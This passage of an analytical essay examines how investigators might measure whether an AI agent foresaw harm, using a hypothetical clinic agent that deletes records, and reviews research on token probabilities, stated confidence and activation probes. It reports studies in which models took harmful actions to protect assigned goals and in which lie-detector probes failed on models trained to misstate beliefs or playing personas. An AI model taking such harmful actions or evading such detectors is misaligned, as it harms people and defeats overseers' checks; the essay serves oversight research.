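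The prediction problem matters more for recklessness. According to Wagner and Abend, a word probability matches the probability of an event if the agent's estimate is correct and the agent samples its answers in proportion to that estimate. An investigator of foresight needs only the second condition, because she wants the agent's own estimate even if it was wrong. If the agent always gives the answer it thinks more likely, it will give a confident "no" whether its credence that the folder is the only copy is 0.40 or 0.02. The answer then doesn't distinguish a reckless deletion from a reasonable one. This matters because many serious risks have probabilities well below one half.

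### Training after pretraining

Models that have only learned to predict text are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Training them to follow instructions usually makes their token probabilities worse. Researchers measure this with *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports the following results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test:

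| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-trained | Error, base | Error, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The instruction-trained Gemma-3-27B was right less than half the time, but its average confidence was about 0.96 if all its calibration error was overconfidence. Other experiments found smaller effects. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after instruction training. Calibration error rose by 13.1 percentage points on average after the training, and by another 2.7 with the markers that divide a chat into turns. Agents normally run on instruction-trained models with these markers.

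*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the loss of calibration as damage. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing. Wagner and Abend think that calling the loss a calibration failure is a category error, since a model that is supposed to give its best answer should concentrate its probability on that answer. Their interpretation explains why the error is usually overconfidence, but it does not make the loss inevitable. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), label smoothing, a change to the training target that discourages extreme probabilities, reduced the error in every combination of model and training data, with little loss of accuracy. On either interpretation, the 0.18 from a heavily trained agent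 need not mean what it would have meant in its base model.

### A token probability that predicts harmful acts

Token probabilities can predict a model's actions surprisingly well. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which the model could protect its goal only by doing the harm. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. One of the mildest harms was sending an outsider an internal meeting schedule, and one of the worst was cancelling an emergency dispatch, knowingly leaving a person to die.

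A short prompt described the two outcomes, labelled them A and B, and asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which it preferred. Jaipersaud and Creager used five wordings and both orders, and renormalised the probabilities of the two letters just as the investigator did for "yes" and "no". They then wrote one of the letters into the transcript as the model's answer and told it to act by issuing a single command. After the letter for the harmful option, it took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 responses. After the letter for refusal, it did so in 71 of 2,520. If w is the probability that the model picks the harmful letter, the rate of harmful action is therefore roughly

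0.034 + 0.947 × w

A choice probability of 0.50 predicts harmful action in about 51% of runs. Two fixed numbers did almost as well on new conflicts as a model that adjusted the numbers for each kind of goal and harm.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the model's answer was already in the transcript when it acted, so the experiment largely shows that its actions match the preference it had just stated. Most conflicts were also easy to predict, since 62 had a choice probability near 0 and 135 had one near 1. The rate of harmful action also varied greatly with the setting. For 94 of the conflicts, Jaipersaud and Creager wrote fictional scenarios containing all the relevant facts. The average probability of the harmful option was 0.375 when the model chose a letter. The model chose harm in 47.8% of responses when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when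 it issued a command. In a simulated mailbox where it first had to find the facts, the rate was 2.8%, mainly because 84% of runs ended without either the harmful act or a refusal.

Jaipersaud and Creager describe the choice probability as a preference, and it should not be read as a credence in harm. The prompts stated what the harmful option involved, so a model that understood them should have had a credence near 1 that the option involved the stated harm in all 252 conflicts. Yet the choice probability ranged from near 0 to near 1. It also rose with the importance of the goal and fell with the severity of the harm. A more important goal can give an agent a reason to accept a harm without making the harm more likely. Together, the model's own rankings of goals and harms explained about 56% of the variation in the score differences on held-out conflicts.

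An agent at the clinic that has a 0.90 probability of deleting the folder might be sure that a backup exists, or it might be sure that the records will be lost and not care. If the agent does care, a higher credence in the harm should make it less likely to delete the folder. Someone who mistook the probability of deletion for the agent's credence in harm would then get the wrong number and also think the credence was rising when it was falling.

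### The case for token probabilities, and its limits

The best case for treating token probabilities as credences starts with their generality. Hofweber and colleagues stress that one can ask a model a yes-or-no question about any claim and get a probability from its own computation, without training a probe. Like a credence, this probability comes in degrees. In base models it often matches how frequently the answers are true, which would be unlikely if it were unrelated to what the model had learned about the world. Token probabilities also affect behaviour. If an agent writes "this is the only copy" while reasoning about what to do, that sentence becomes part of the text from which it computes its next command. The experiment with the inserted letters shows how strongly a few written words can control the next action.

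Hofweber and colleagues deny that models trained only to predict text have beliefs, but allow that later training for truthfulness may create them. However, the good calibration comes mainly from these base models, and later training often destroys it. On this account, then, the models with the most trustworthy token probabilities have no credences for those probabilities to measure. A defender could fairly reply that calibration is a standard for good credences, and that an overconfident agent still has credences. But this reply gives up much of the evidence that token probabilities measure credence in the first place.

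The effect on behaviour also doesn't show that the agent acts on the probability. Once the program has picked a token, the network receives the token without its probability. An agent that wrote "no" at 0.82 and one that wrote it at 0.99 have the same word in their transcripts. Any difference in their later behaviour must come from activations that also helped to produce those probabilities. This makes the token probability look more like an effect of the agent's credence than the credence itself.

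Finally, the investigator's 0.18 depends on a question that the agent probably never faced when it acted. She adds the question to a copy of the session, so she can repeat the measurement with different wordings, in both orders, and with the opposite question, "Does another copy exist?" If the probability of "yes" stays near 0.18 for the first question and near 0.82 for the second, she has some evidence of a stable state behind the answers. If the readings scatter between 0.02 and 0.60, she has no good reason to pick one of them as what the agent foresaw. If every version gives a firm "no", the agent may still have thought the loss quite possible and simply given its best guess.

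## Stated confidence

A yes-or-no answer can hide how likely the agent thought the loss was, so an investigator can ask for the likelihood instead. Suppose the investigator asks the clinic's agent how likely it is that deleting the folder will destroy the only copy of the records, and it answers "5%". That is below the 0.10 threshold, so the deletion was reasonable judged by that answer, even though the token probabilities gave 0.18.

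The stated 5% has two advantages over the token probability of 0.18. It is explicitly about the records, whereas the token probability is about the next word. Anyone who can talk to the agent can also get the stated figure, even without access to the agent's probabilities or activations. But the agent produces the figure in the same way as any other text, so the investigator needs to know what inside the agent led to it.

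### Ways of asking

Researchers ask for confidence as a number, a choice from an ordered scale, or an ordinary likelihood word. The main scale in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) has ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), and each class counts as the midpoint of its range. An agent that picked "No chance" would therefore score 0.05 whether it put the risk at 9% or at one in a million. At L = 9 this hardly matters, since both figures are under the threshold of 0.1. At L = 99 the threshold is 0.01, so a deletion would be reckless at 9% and reasonable at one in a million, but both would get the same score.

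Numerical confidence ratings are often less fine-grained than their scale suggests. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked the open model Gemma 4 31B to rate its confidence in its answers to hard science questions from 0 to 100. Of its 296 valid ratings, 292 were 100, although only 60% of those answers were right.

Studies also differ in when they ask for the model's confidence. Kim and Kang had models give an answer and its probability in the same reply. Others collect the answer first and ask about confidence in a later query. The two methods agree only moderately. Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between the ratings Gemma 3 27B gave along with its answers and those it gave the same answers later, so each set accounts for about 40% of the variance in the other.

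An answer given after the act may not show what the agent foresaw, because the question may prompt a judgement the agent had never made. Suppose the agent deleted the folder without considering patient records. When the investigator asks about them, it looks back at the file names, sees that they suggest a clinic, and answers "40%". The information was available to it, which supports a finding of negligence. But recklessness requires awareness at the time, and the agent may have formed the 40% estimate only when asked. By then, it may also have seen the results of its command.

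Asking the agent before the deletion to estimate the risk of data loss avoids hindsight, but it may also lead the agent to look for a backup when it otherwise wouldn't have. The best evidence is probably an estimate that the agent writes unprompted while deciding what to do, but an investigator can't count on finding one.

### How a model arrives at the number

Experiments can partly settle whether a later query creates a judgement or retrieves one. Kumaran and colleagues studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions. They showed the model a question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon after which it had to name one of the ten classes. Since activations depend only on the text so far, those at the line break could reflect the answer but not the request for a rating. If they help to determine the rating, the model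 must have begun to judge its answer before it was asked to.

They first tried steering the model. They averaged the activations for 25 answers with the highest ratings and 25 with the lowest, took the difference, and added or subtracted it while the model processed other questions. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. The effect of steering at the final colon peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

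Other experiments pointed the same way:

- **Restoring.** Replacing the answer's tokens with averages, so that the model could not tell what it had answered, drove the stated confidence down to the lowest class. Putting back the original activations at the line break in one layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence. Doing so at the next token recovered none.
- **Swapping.** Transplanting the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activations were carrying something about confidence as well as about the particular answer.
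- **Blocking.** Preventing the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. With a very short request for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the line break changed about 21%.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result around the end of the answer, and retrieves it when someone asks for a rating. The effects are partial, and the researchers describe this as the main route but allow that there may be others. With the full ten-class prompt, blocking the direct link from the colon to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information can travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

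They also checked whether the stored judgement was simply the answer's token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities (the mean, lowest, highest, variance, first and last) together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. So at least in Gemma 3, stated confidence reflects more than token probability.

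These findings give some support to using later queries, but they apply to agents only with care. The experiments found a judgement about whether a trivia answer was right. They do not show that a model also estimates, unasked, what harm its commands will do. The text before the line break also told Gemma that it was looking at an answer it had given, which may itself prompt an assessment, and an agent in the middle of a task usually has no such cue.

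The timing of the judgement also matters. Steering changed the rating when applied at the answer's last token, but not when applied at its first token or just before the answer began. If commands are like answers, an agent's judgement of a deletion command forms as it finishes writing the command, too late to affect the choice of that command. Written reasoning could change this. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in text before answering, information about the eventual rating built up through the reasoning and peaked at its end. An agent that first reasons its way to deleting the folder could therefore already have a judgement of the plan before it writes the command.

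### The gap between stated confidence and token probability

The two measures often differ widely on the same answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, audited small open models and concentrated on five that developers had trained to follow instructions. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, and a follow-up query asked for a probability between 0 and 1. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would be right about one time in ten:

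| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, which puts its average between 0.85 and 0.98. It was also 25 to 60 points above the token probability for the same answers. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not change the direction of either gap for any model.

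This overconfidence would matter at the clinic if the investigator got her 5% indirectly. Suppose the agent answers that a backup exists and says it is 95% sure, and she subtracts that from 100 to get a 5% chance of harm. On questions as hard as these, models this confident were right only about a quarter of the time. The 5% would then be a very poor estimate of the danger, though it might still be what the agent believed.

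On the four easier question sets, the difference in calibration error was small or mixed in sign, so the gap depends on the task as well as the model. Its size also depends on the investigator's choice to renormalise the token probabilities over the valid answers, which changed the token probability's calibration error by an average of 0.149 across all the models, question sets and prompts in the main audit. Some replies gave no usable confidence to compare. With one wording of the question, Mistral-7B gave one in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of the five question sets.

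All five models are far smaller than those behind most current agents, but larger models can also be poorly calibrated. In Kumaran's data, GPT-4o was right on 31.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and its ratings on the ten-class scale had a calibration error of 0.408.

Whether token probability is a better measure than stated confidence can depend on the prompt, so the table alone doesn't show which is better. This is one reason earlier comparisons disagreed. Kim and Kang measured the prompt's effect on token probabilities for the same answers. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was better than token probability after a bare question but worse than token probability after the prompt that had produced the answers. The better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only reversals that were clear of sampling error. There were also 8 reversals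 when they compared calibration error.

Whether an agent's stated confidence appears more or less reliable than its token probabilities may therefore depend on where the investigator read the probabilities. The reasons for reading them in the agent's actual session apply here too. But no reading can establish which measure is the agent's credence, because a measure can predict errors well without being what the agent believed.

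### Likelihood words

Agents that mention risk often describe it in words rather than numbers. An agent might write "data loss is possible" or "data loss is unlikely" in its notes. To compare such a remark with the 0.10 threshold, someone has to turn it into a number.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares how 19 models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5, and people interpret 11 expressions of probability. Each model rated each expression from 0 to 100 ten times, and the human ratings were averages from 20 earlier studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same ratings for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated the other expressions somewhat higher than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with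 each other about this word, and some place it near 0 while others place it near 50.

Words for low probabilities matter most for recklessness, but the evidence on them is weaker. The models rated both "unlikely" and "likely" above the human averages. When the models gave only a number, the gap was about 2 points larger for the negative words, which Petridis and colleagues call suggestive. This difference was borderline statistically significant and disappeared when the models also had to explain their answers. A two-point bias would matter less than the range of probabilities each word can cover. Someone who writes "unlikely" could mean 0.05 or 0.20, and the threshold lies between them.

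In a two-way version of the test, a model chose a word for a given number, and a separate query then asked it what number the word meant. Most models gave a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. For those few, an investigator can't recover the agent's estimate by asking the same model what it means by "unlikely".

Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models assigned a higher probability to the same likelihood word when it was attached to a statement they believed than when it was attached to one they disbelieved. The effect was much larger than in people. If that finding is right, the number an agent attaches to "data loss is possible" depends partly on how likely it already thinks the loss is.

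### Commitment and correctness

Anyone who relies on a model's stated confidence, in whatever format, assumes that it reflects how likely the model thinks its answer is to be true. Kumaran tested whether it instead reflects how ready the model is to stand by the answer.

The experiment had two phases. In the first, a model answered a question and then, in a separate query, rated how likely the answer was to be correct. It was not told that it could later withhold the answer. In the second, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose between showing the answer to a fictitious user (committing) and replying "I don't know" (abstaining). The standard instructions urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option.

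Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without written reasoning, on short factual questions with four options and science questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode reasoned in writing first, and also answered two harder sets, including the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. For comparison, Kumaran recorded the token probability of the chosen option, corrected with a temperature fitted on separate questions. These temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8 for the non-reasoning models, which shows how extreme the raw probabilities were.

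He then measured how well each signal predicted two things about the same answers, namely whether the model would abstain and whether the answer was correct. The difference is the *decision–truth gap*:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means that the signal predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right. For the non-reasoning models, ratings on the ten-class scale had a gap of between 0.05 and 0.26 in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.13. The median gap for token probability was 0.02. Stated confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of between 0.53 and 0.65, against 0.62 to 0.80 for token probability. For the reasoning models, stated confidence had a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

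Without the cautionary wording in the instructions, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the factual questions instead of 72%, but its stated confidence still predicted whether it would abstain better than it predicted whether its answer was correct.

### The threshold explanation

A positive gap does not by itself show that stated confidence is about commitment. Suppose a model's confidence is nothing but an imperfect estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever it is below 0.5:

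| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | Commit |
| 2 | 0.8 | No | Commit |
| 3 | 0.4 | Yes | Abstain |
| 4 | 0.3 | No | Abstain |

A rule sets each decision from confidence alone, so confidence predicts the decisions perfectly and its AUROC for abstention is 1. Confidence ranks a correct answer above a wrong one in three of the four possible pairs, so its AUROC for correctness is 0.75. The two AUROCs differ by 0.25 even though there is no separate readiness to commit.

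Kumaran recognises this and tries to rule it out. He treats token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about correctness. He fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability and keeps what is left over, which is the amount by which each rating is higher or lower than the line predicts. If stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, he argues, this residual should be noise and predict nothing. If it also contains a commitment component, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness. He then does the reverse, removing from token probability whatever stated confidence predicts. For the non-reasoning models, the average results were:

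| Residual | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after removing token probability | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Token probability, after removing stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of stated confidence that token probability does not explain helps predict whether the model will keep its answer, but not whether the answer is right. Kumaran takes this as evidence for a commitment component. The measures differ almost entirely in the correctness column, since the difference between 0.66 and 0.63 was not statistically reliable.

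His test rules out noise that enters only when the model writes down its rating, but it can't distinguish a readiness to commit from an error in the model's own estimate that affects both the rating and the decision. In his threshold explanation, the model abstains when its confidence is too low, and that confidence includes the noise. Suppose two answers have the same evidence behind them, but random error makes the model rate one at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. If the threshold lies between them, the model will commit to the first and abstain on the second. The error then predicts the decision but not whether the answer is correct, which is the pattern he found.

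He also argues that in several cases the residual was related to correctness in the wrong direction. Answers with higher ratings than their token probability predicted were slightly less likely to be correct, and more evidence about correctness should not have that effect. But the reversal could also arise if both measures shared some error and stated confidence tracked the truth more weakly, because high stated confidence for a given token probability would then be a sign of that error.

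The residual test is also weaker for reasoning models, which are closer to the models that now run agents. Token probability is a poor proxy for the evidence in reasoning models because the written reasoning resolves most of the uncertainty. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them.

### Steering the decision

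Kumaran also examined the internal activations of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. A probe on the activations just after the answer, before the model had read anything about abstaining, predicted Gemma 4's later decision whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

To test for a causal role, he built two steering directions in Gemma 4, one from the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence and the other from the difference between answers with high and low token probability. The directions partly overlapped, so he removed the shared part from each. He then added what remained of each to the activations at the point where the model chose between committing and abstaining, on 200 questions he had not used to build them. Steering towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high stated confidence reduced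 abstention only slightly, probably because the model already rarely abstained. Steering with the token probability direction also changed the decision. He did not try this in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate, so the causal evidence comes from only one model.

The steering result shows that an internal state linked to stated confidence, and distinct from token probability, can influence what Gemma 4 does, as the standard of use requires of a belief. The result doesn't show that this state is readiness rather than belief, since making a model less convinced of its answer should also make it abstain more.

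Kumaran accepts that an estimate can be inaccurate and still be a form of confidence, and that stated confidence carries some information about correctness. His evidence shows that stated confidence predicts these models' decisions better than it predicts whether their answers are right. A mistaken belief would produce the same pattern, since someone who wrongly thinks an answer is right will express confidence in it and stand by it. To show that the ratings measure readiness to commit, an experiment would have to change how much the model stands to lose by committing before it gives its rating, keep the evidence the same, and check whether the rating changes. Experiments that penalise wrong answers come closer to this test.

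### What "5% chance of harm" might report

When a model answers a quiz question, thinking the answer correct and being ready to give it usually go together. But the agent in the clinic can be certain that the records will be lost and still be ready to delete them. Its 5% is a claim about the folder, not a rating of its own answer, so Kumaran's results do not apply directly, though they do suggest how the figure could mislead. If what an agent is about to do shapes its statements about risk, "5% chance of data loss" could mean little more than that it has decided to go ahead. Low stated risks would then predict deletions very well but be little evidence of whether the agent foresaw the harm.

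Statements of general confidence are even less useful. An agent that writes "I am 95% confident in this step" may mean that the command will run, that it will free the space, or that it is what the user wanted. None of these implies a 5% credence in losing the records. Asking about a fact, such as whether another copy exists, without mentioning the agent's decision is safer. Kim and Kang found that models' stated confidence is biased towards their own wrong answers, which is another reason not to ask about the agent's own work.

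The investigator can also test the stated 5% on copies of the session from before the deletion. In one set, she changes only the evidence, such as the log entries about backups, and a credence in the harm should change with it. In another set, she leaves the files alone and gives the agent a stronger reason to delete, such as a booking system that will stop working unless the agent frees space within minutes. Urgency isn't evidence about backups, so a credence in the harm should stay at about 0.05. If the stated risk drops to 1% when deletion becomes urgent, the figure depends on the agent's decision. If the agent says 5% whatever the log contains, the number is probably a stock phrase.

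## Probe readouts of internal activations

If the agent's 5% might be a stock phrase, the investigator can examine its internal activations instead. She needs a probe to convert those activations into a probability that the folder is the only copy, and she can fit one without changing the network.

### Building a probe

Suppose the investigator has records of 2,000 earlier sessions in which the same agent was about to delete a folder. She runs the network on each session up to the last token before the command and saves the activations there from one layer. Call this list of numbers h. She labels the case 1 if the folder was the only copy of something important and 0 if it wasn't. Then she fits a logistic model:

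p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The expression w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but if h were just 0.5 and −1.2, the weights 1.0 and 0.9, and b 0.175, then w·h + b would be 0.50 − 1.08 + 0.175 = −0.405, and p would be 0.40, the readout for the clinic's folder.

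A computer finds w and b by minimising a penalty across the 2,000 cases. The penalty is −ln p for a case labelled 1 and −ln(1 − p) for a case labelled 0, so the penalty for a readout of 0.40 is 0.92 if the folder was the only copy and 0.51 if it wasn't. If 40% of the cases with some pattern of activations were harmful, a readout of 0.40 gives the lowest average penalty for that pattern. Fitting therefore moves the readouts towards the frequencies in the training cases, which is why probes are often well calibrated on similar cases.

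She must then test the probe on new cases, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit chance patterns in 2,000 sessions. Holding back whole clinics is safer than holding back random sessions, since the probe could otherwise score well just by identifying the clinic. She can also shuffle the labels and refit the probe, which should bring the AUROC down to about 0.5.

The token probability of 0.18 came from nearly the same formula. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" was −1.5, and 1/(1 + exp(1.5)) is 0.18. The network computes each score as a weighted sum of its final activations, so this probability is also a logistic readout. But the model learned those weights during training, whereas the probe learned its weights from the investigator's labels.

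### A probe on a forecasting model

Many tests of probes use quiz questions or simple statements. A model may have read the answer to a quiz question during training, so its uncertainty is partly about what it remembers. Forecasting real events is closer to foresight, which requires the agent to estimate something that hasn't happened yet from incomplete evidence.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. One question was which court would hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. The prompts usually included news articles, and the model had to reason in writing, give a short answer and state the probability that the answer was correct. The prompts stated that the model would be scored by the Brier rule, which rewards honest probabilities.

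The probe learned to predict whether the final answer would be correct. It took activations from layer 21 of 36, combined them across the prompt and the reasoning, and applied a logistic formula. Sarfati and colleagues tested it on 302 questions, running each ten times. The probe and stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated. Stated confidence was too high mainly above 0.5. Answers with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

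They also tried questions from news sources unlike those in the training set, and fitted new probes to two GLM models without changing the models themselves:

| Model and questions | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis 8B, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Eternis 8B, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Eternis 8B, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 |
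| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe had a smaller error than stated confidence every time, though its error on the Al Jazeera questions was about three times as large as on the main test. The probe also ranked answers better than stated confidence did for both GLM models. However, GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the reasoning that the probe was reading, and when the researchers removed those runs, the probe's ranking advantage for that model was no longer statistically reliable. The advantage for GLM-4.5-Air remained after a similar check.

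The comparison of calibration is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the probe's training fitted its numbers to known outcomes, while the stated numbers were not corrected. Since the two measures ranked the main test's answers equally well, rescaling the stated numbers against the same outcomes might have removed much of the gap. Sarfati and colleagues did rescale stated confidence in a separate experiment on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The rescaled numbers had a calibration error of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe, although the probe still ranked answers better than any alternative.

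More direct evidence about foresight comes from probes applied at the end of the prompt, which reached an AUROC of about 0.76 before the model had written any reasoning. The useful information was therefore present early enough to influence the answer. But all ten runs of a question have the same activations at that point, so the probe can't distinguish between them and may be recognising hard questions.

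Sarfati and colleagues also removed news articles one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the model's stated probability by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the written reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary repeated runs. The probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of the 107. So the probe responded to evidence, as a credence should, even where the written reasoning didn't reflect the evidence's effect. The researchers call the probe a lie detector on this basis, which seems too strong, since the model's stated probability had also moved.

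The main limitation for the clinic is that this probe estimates whether the model's own answer is correct, while the investigator needs to estimate whether a deletion will do harm. The forecaster also did not cause the events it predicted.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

The probe's weights w define a direction in activation space, and moving along it raises the readout. If models stated the same estimate that a probe for accuracy reads, a probe for stated confidence should find a similar direction. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tested for this similarity in the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, using questions on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions.

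Researchers measured the model's accuracy by asking it each question 50 times and calculating the share of correct answers. A linear probe predicted this share from activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer. Another probe predicted the model's stated confidence from activations on a prompt that asked it to rate its chance of success without solving the problem. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on new questions.

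The two directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also ran a more convincing test. They removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and found that a new probe could still explain 96–99% as much of the variance in stated confidence as before. Removing the ten best directions for stated confidence left 72–96% of the explained variance in accuracy.

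At the clinic, then, the agent could compute the probe readout of 0.40 and the stated risk of 5% largely separately, so they need not be two noisy measurements of one state. Asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply may even make the two signals oppose each other. In another comparison, which used the difference between high and low cases instead of fitted probes, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. An agent that writes a risk estimate in the middle of a task is closer to the second condition.

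Miao and Ungar conclude that the model knows when it is likely to be wrong and fails to say so, but their results don't establish that it knows. The activations contain the question, and a probe may be able to predict from the question alone how often models of this kind fail on it, even if the model has drawn no conclusion about its chances. Miao and Ungar also caution that their models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and that larger ones may differ.

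### Probes that learn something other than truth

A probe can predict its labels well without having found anything that represents truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed this with LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta. They rebuilt an earlier method by Azaria and Mitchell, which trains probes on labelled true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes did fairly well on subjects they had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the results for probes on the last layer:

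| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated, no negations in training | 40.8% | 55.5% |
| Negated, with negations from the other subject in training | 52.6% | 56.7% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The 40.8% score is below chance, which is expected if the probe often ignored the "not". The probes in the last row had also seen the plain versions of the test statements during training, but still did little better than guessing. A probe that ignores negation might give a high reading for both "another copy exists" and "no other copy exists".

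More varied training data would help, but Levinstein and Herrmann think it wouldn't fix the underlying problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and those are mostly statements that people commonly believe and can easily look up. A probe that learned "true and commonly believed" would get the same score on them as one that learned "true". At the clinic, a probe might learn that folders with "old" in their names are usually duplicates. It would do well except in the one important case, where such a folder was the only copy.

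They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 and that needs no labels. It trains a probe on statements and their negations so that the two readouts for each pair add up to about 1. A penalty equal to the square of the smaller readout keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The penalty is 0.16 for readouts of 0.40 for harm and 0.60 for no harm, but only 0.0001 for readouts of 0.01 and 0.99, so the probe learns to give extreme numbers whatever the model's credence is. On LLaMA 30B, these probes were right between 50% and 57% of the time. In the last layer, they had mostly learned to detect negation, with an average readout of 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of the statements in each group were true.

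LLaMA 30B is now very old, and these results can't show that probes fail on current models. Later work has found better performance on some tasks and new failures on others. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt gave the model a reason to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Both probes did much worse on 13 models that had been trained to say the opposite of what they believed, as confirmed in their written reasoning. A detector that read this reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the experiment had selected beliefs that showed up there. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

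Role-play can also make probes less reliable. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and checked 8,916 responses by hand. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the task was to separate correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. Agents' instructions often assign them a role. If the clinic's agent had been told to act as a technician who trusts the backup system, its probe readout might partly reflect what such a technician would think.

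### Whose probability is it?

Another objection is that even a probe that generalised perfectly might not report what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by relying entirely on advice from an uncle who is always wrong. When the uncle predicts a rise, the forecaster predicts a fall. The forecasts are excellent and contain no information except what the uncle provided, but they are not what he believes. A probe is like the forecaster because it is trained to convert whatever is in the activations into the most accurate numbers it can.

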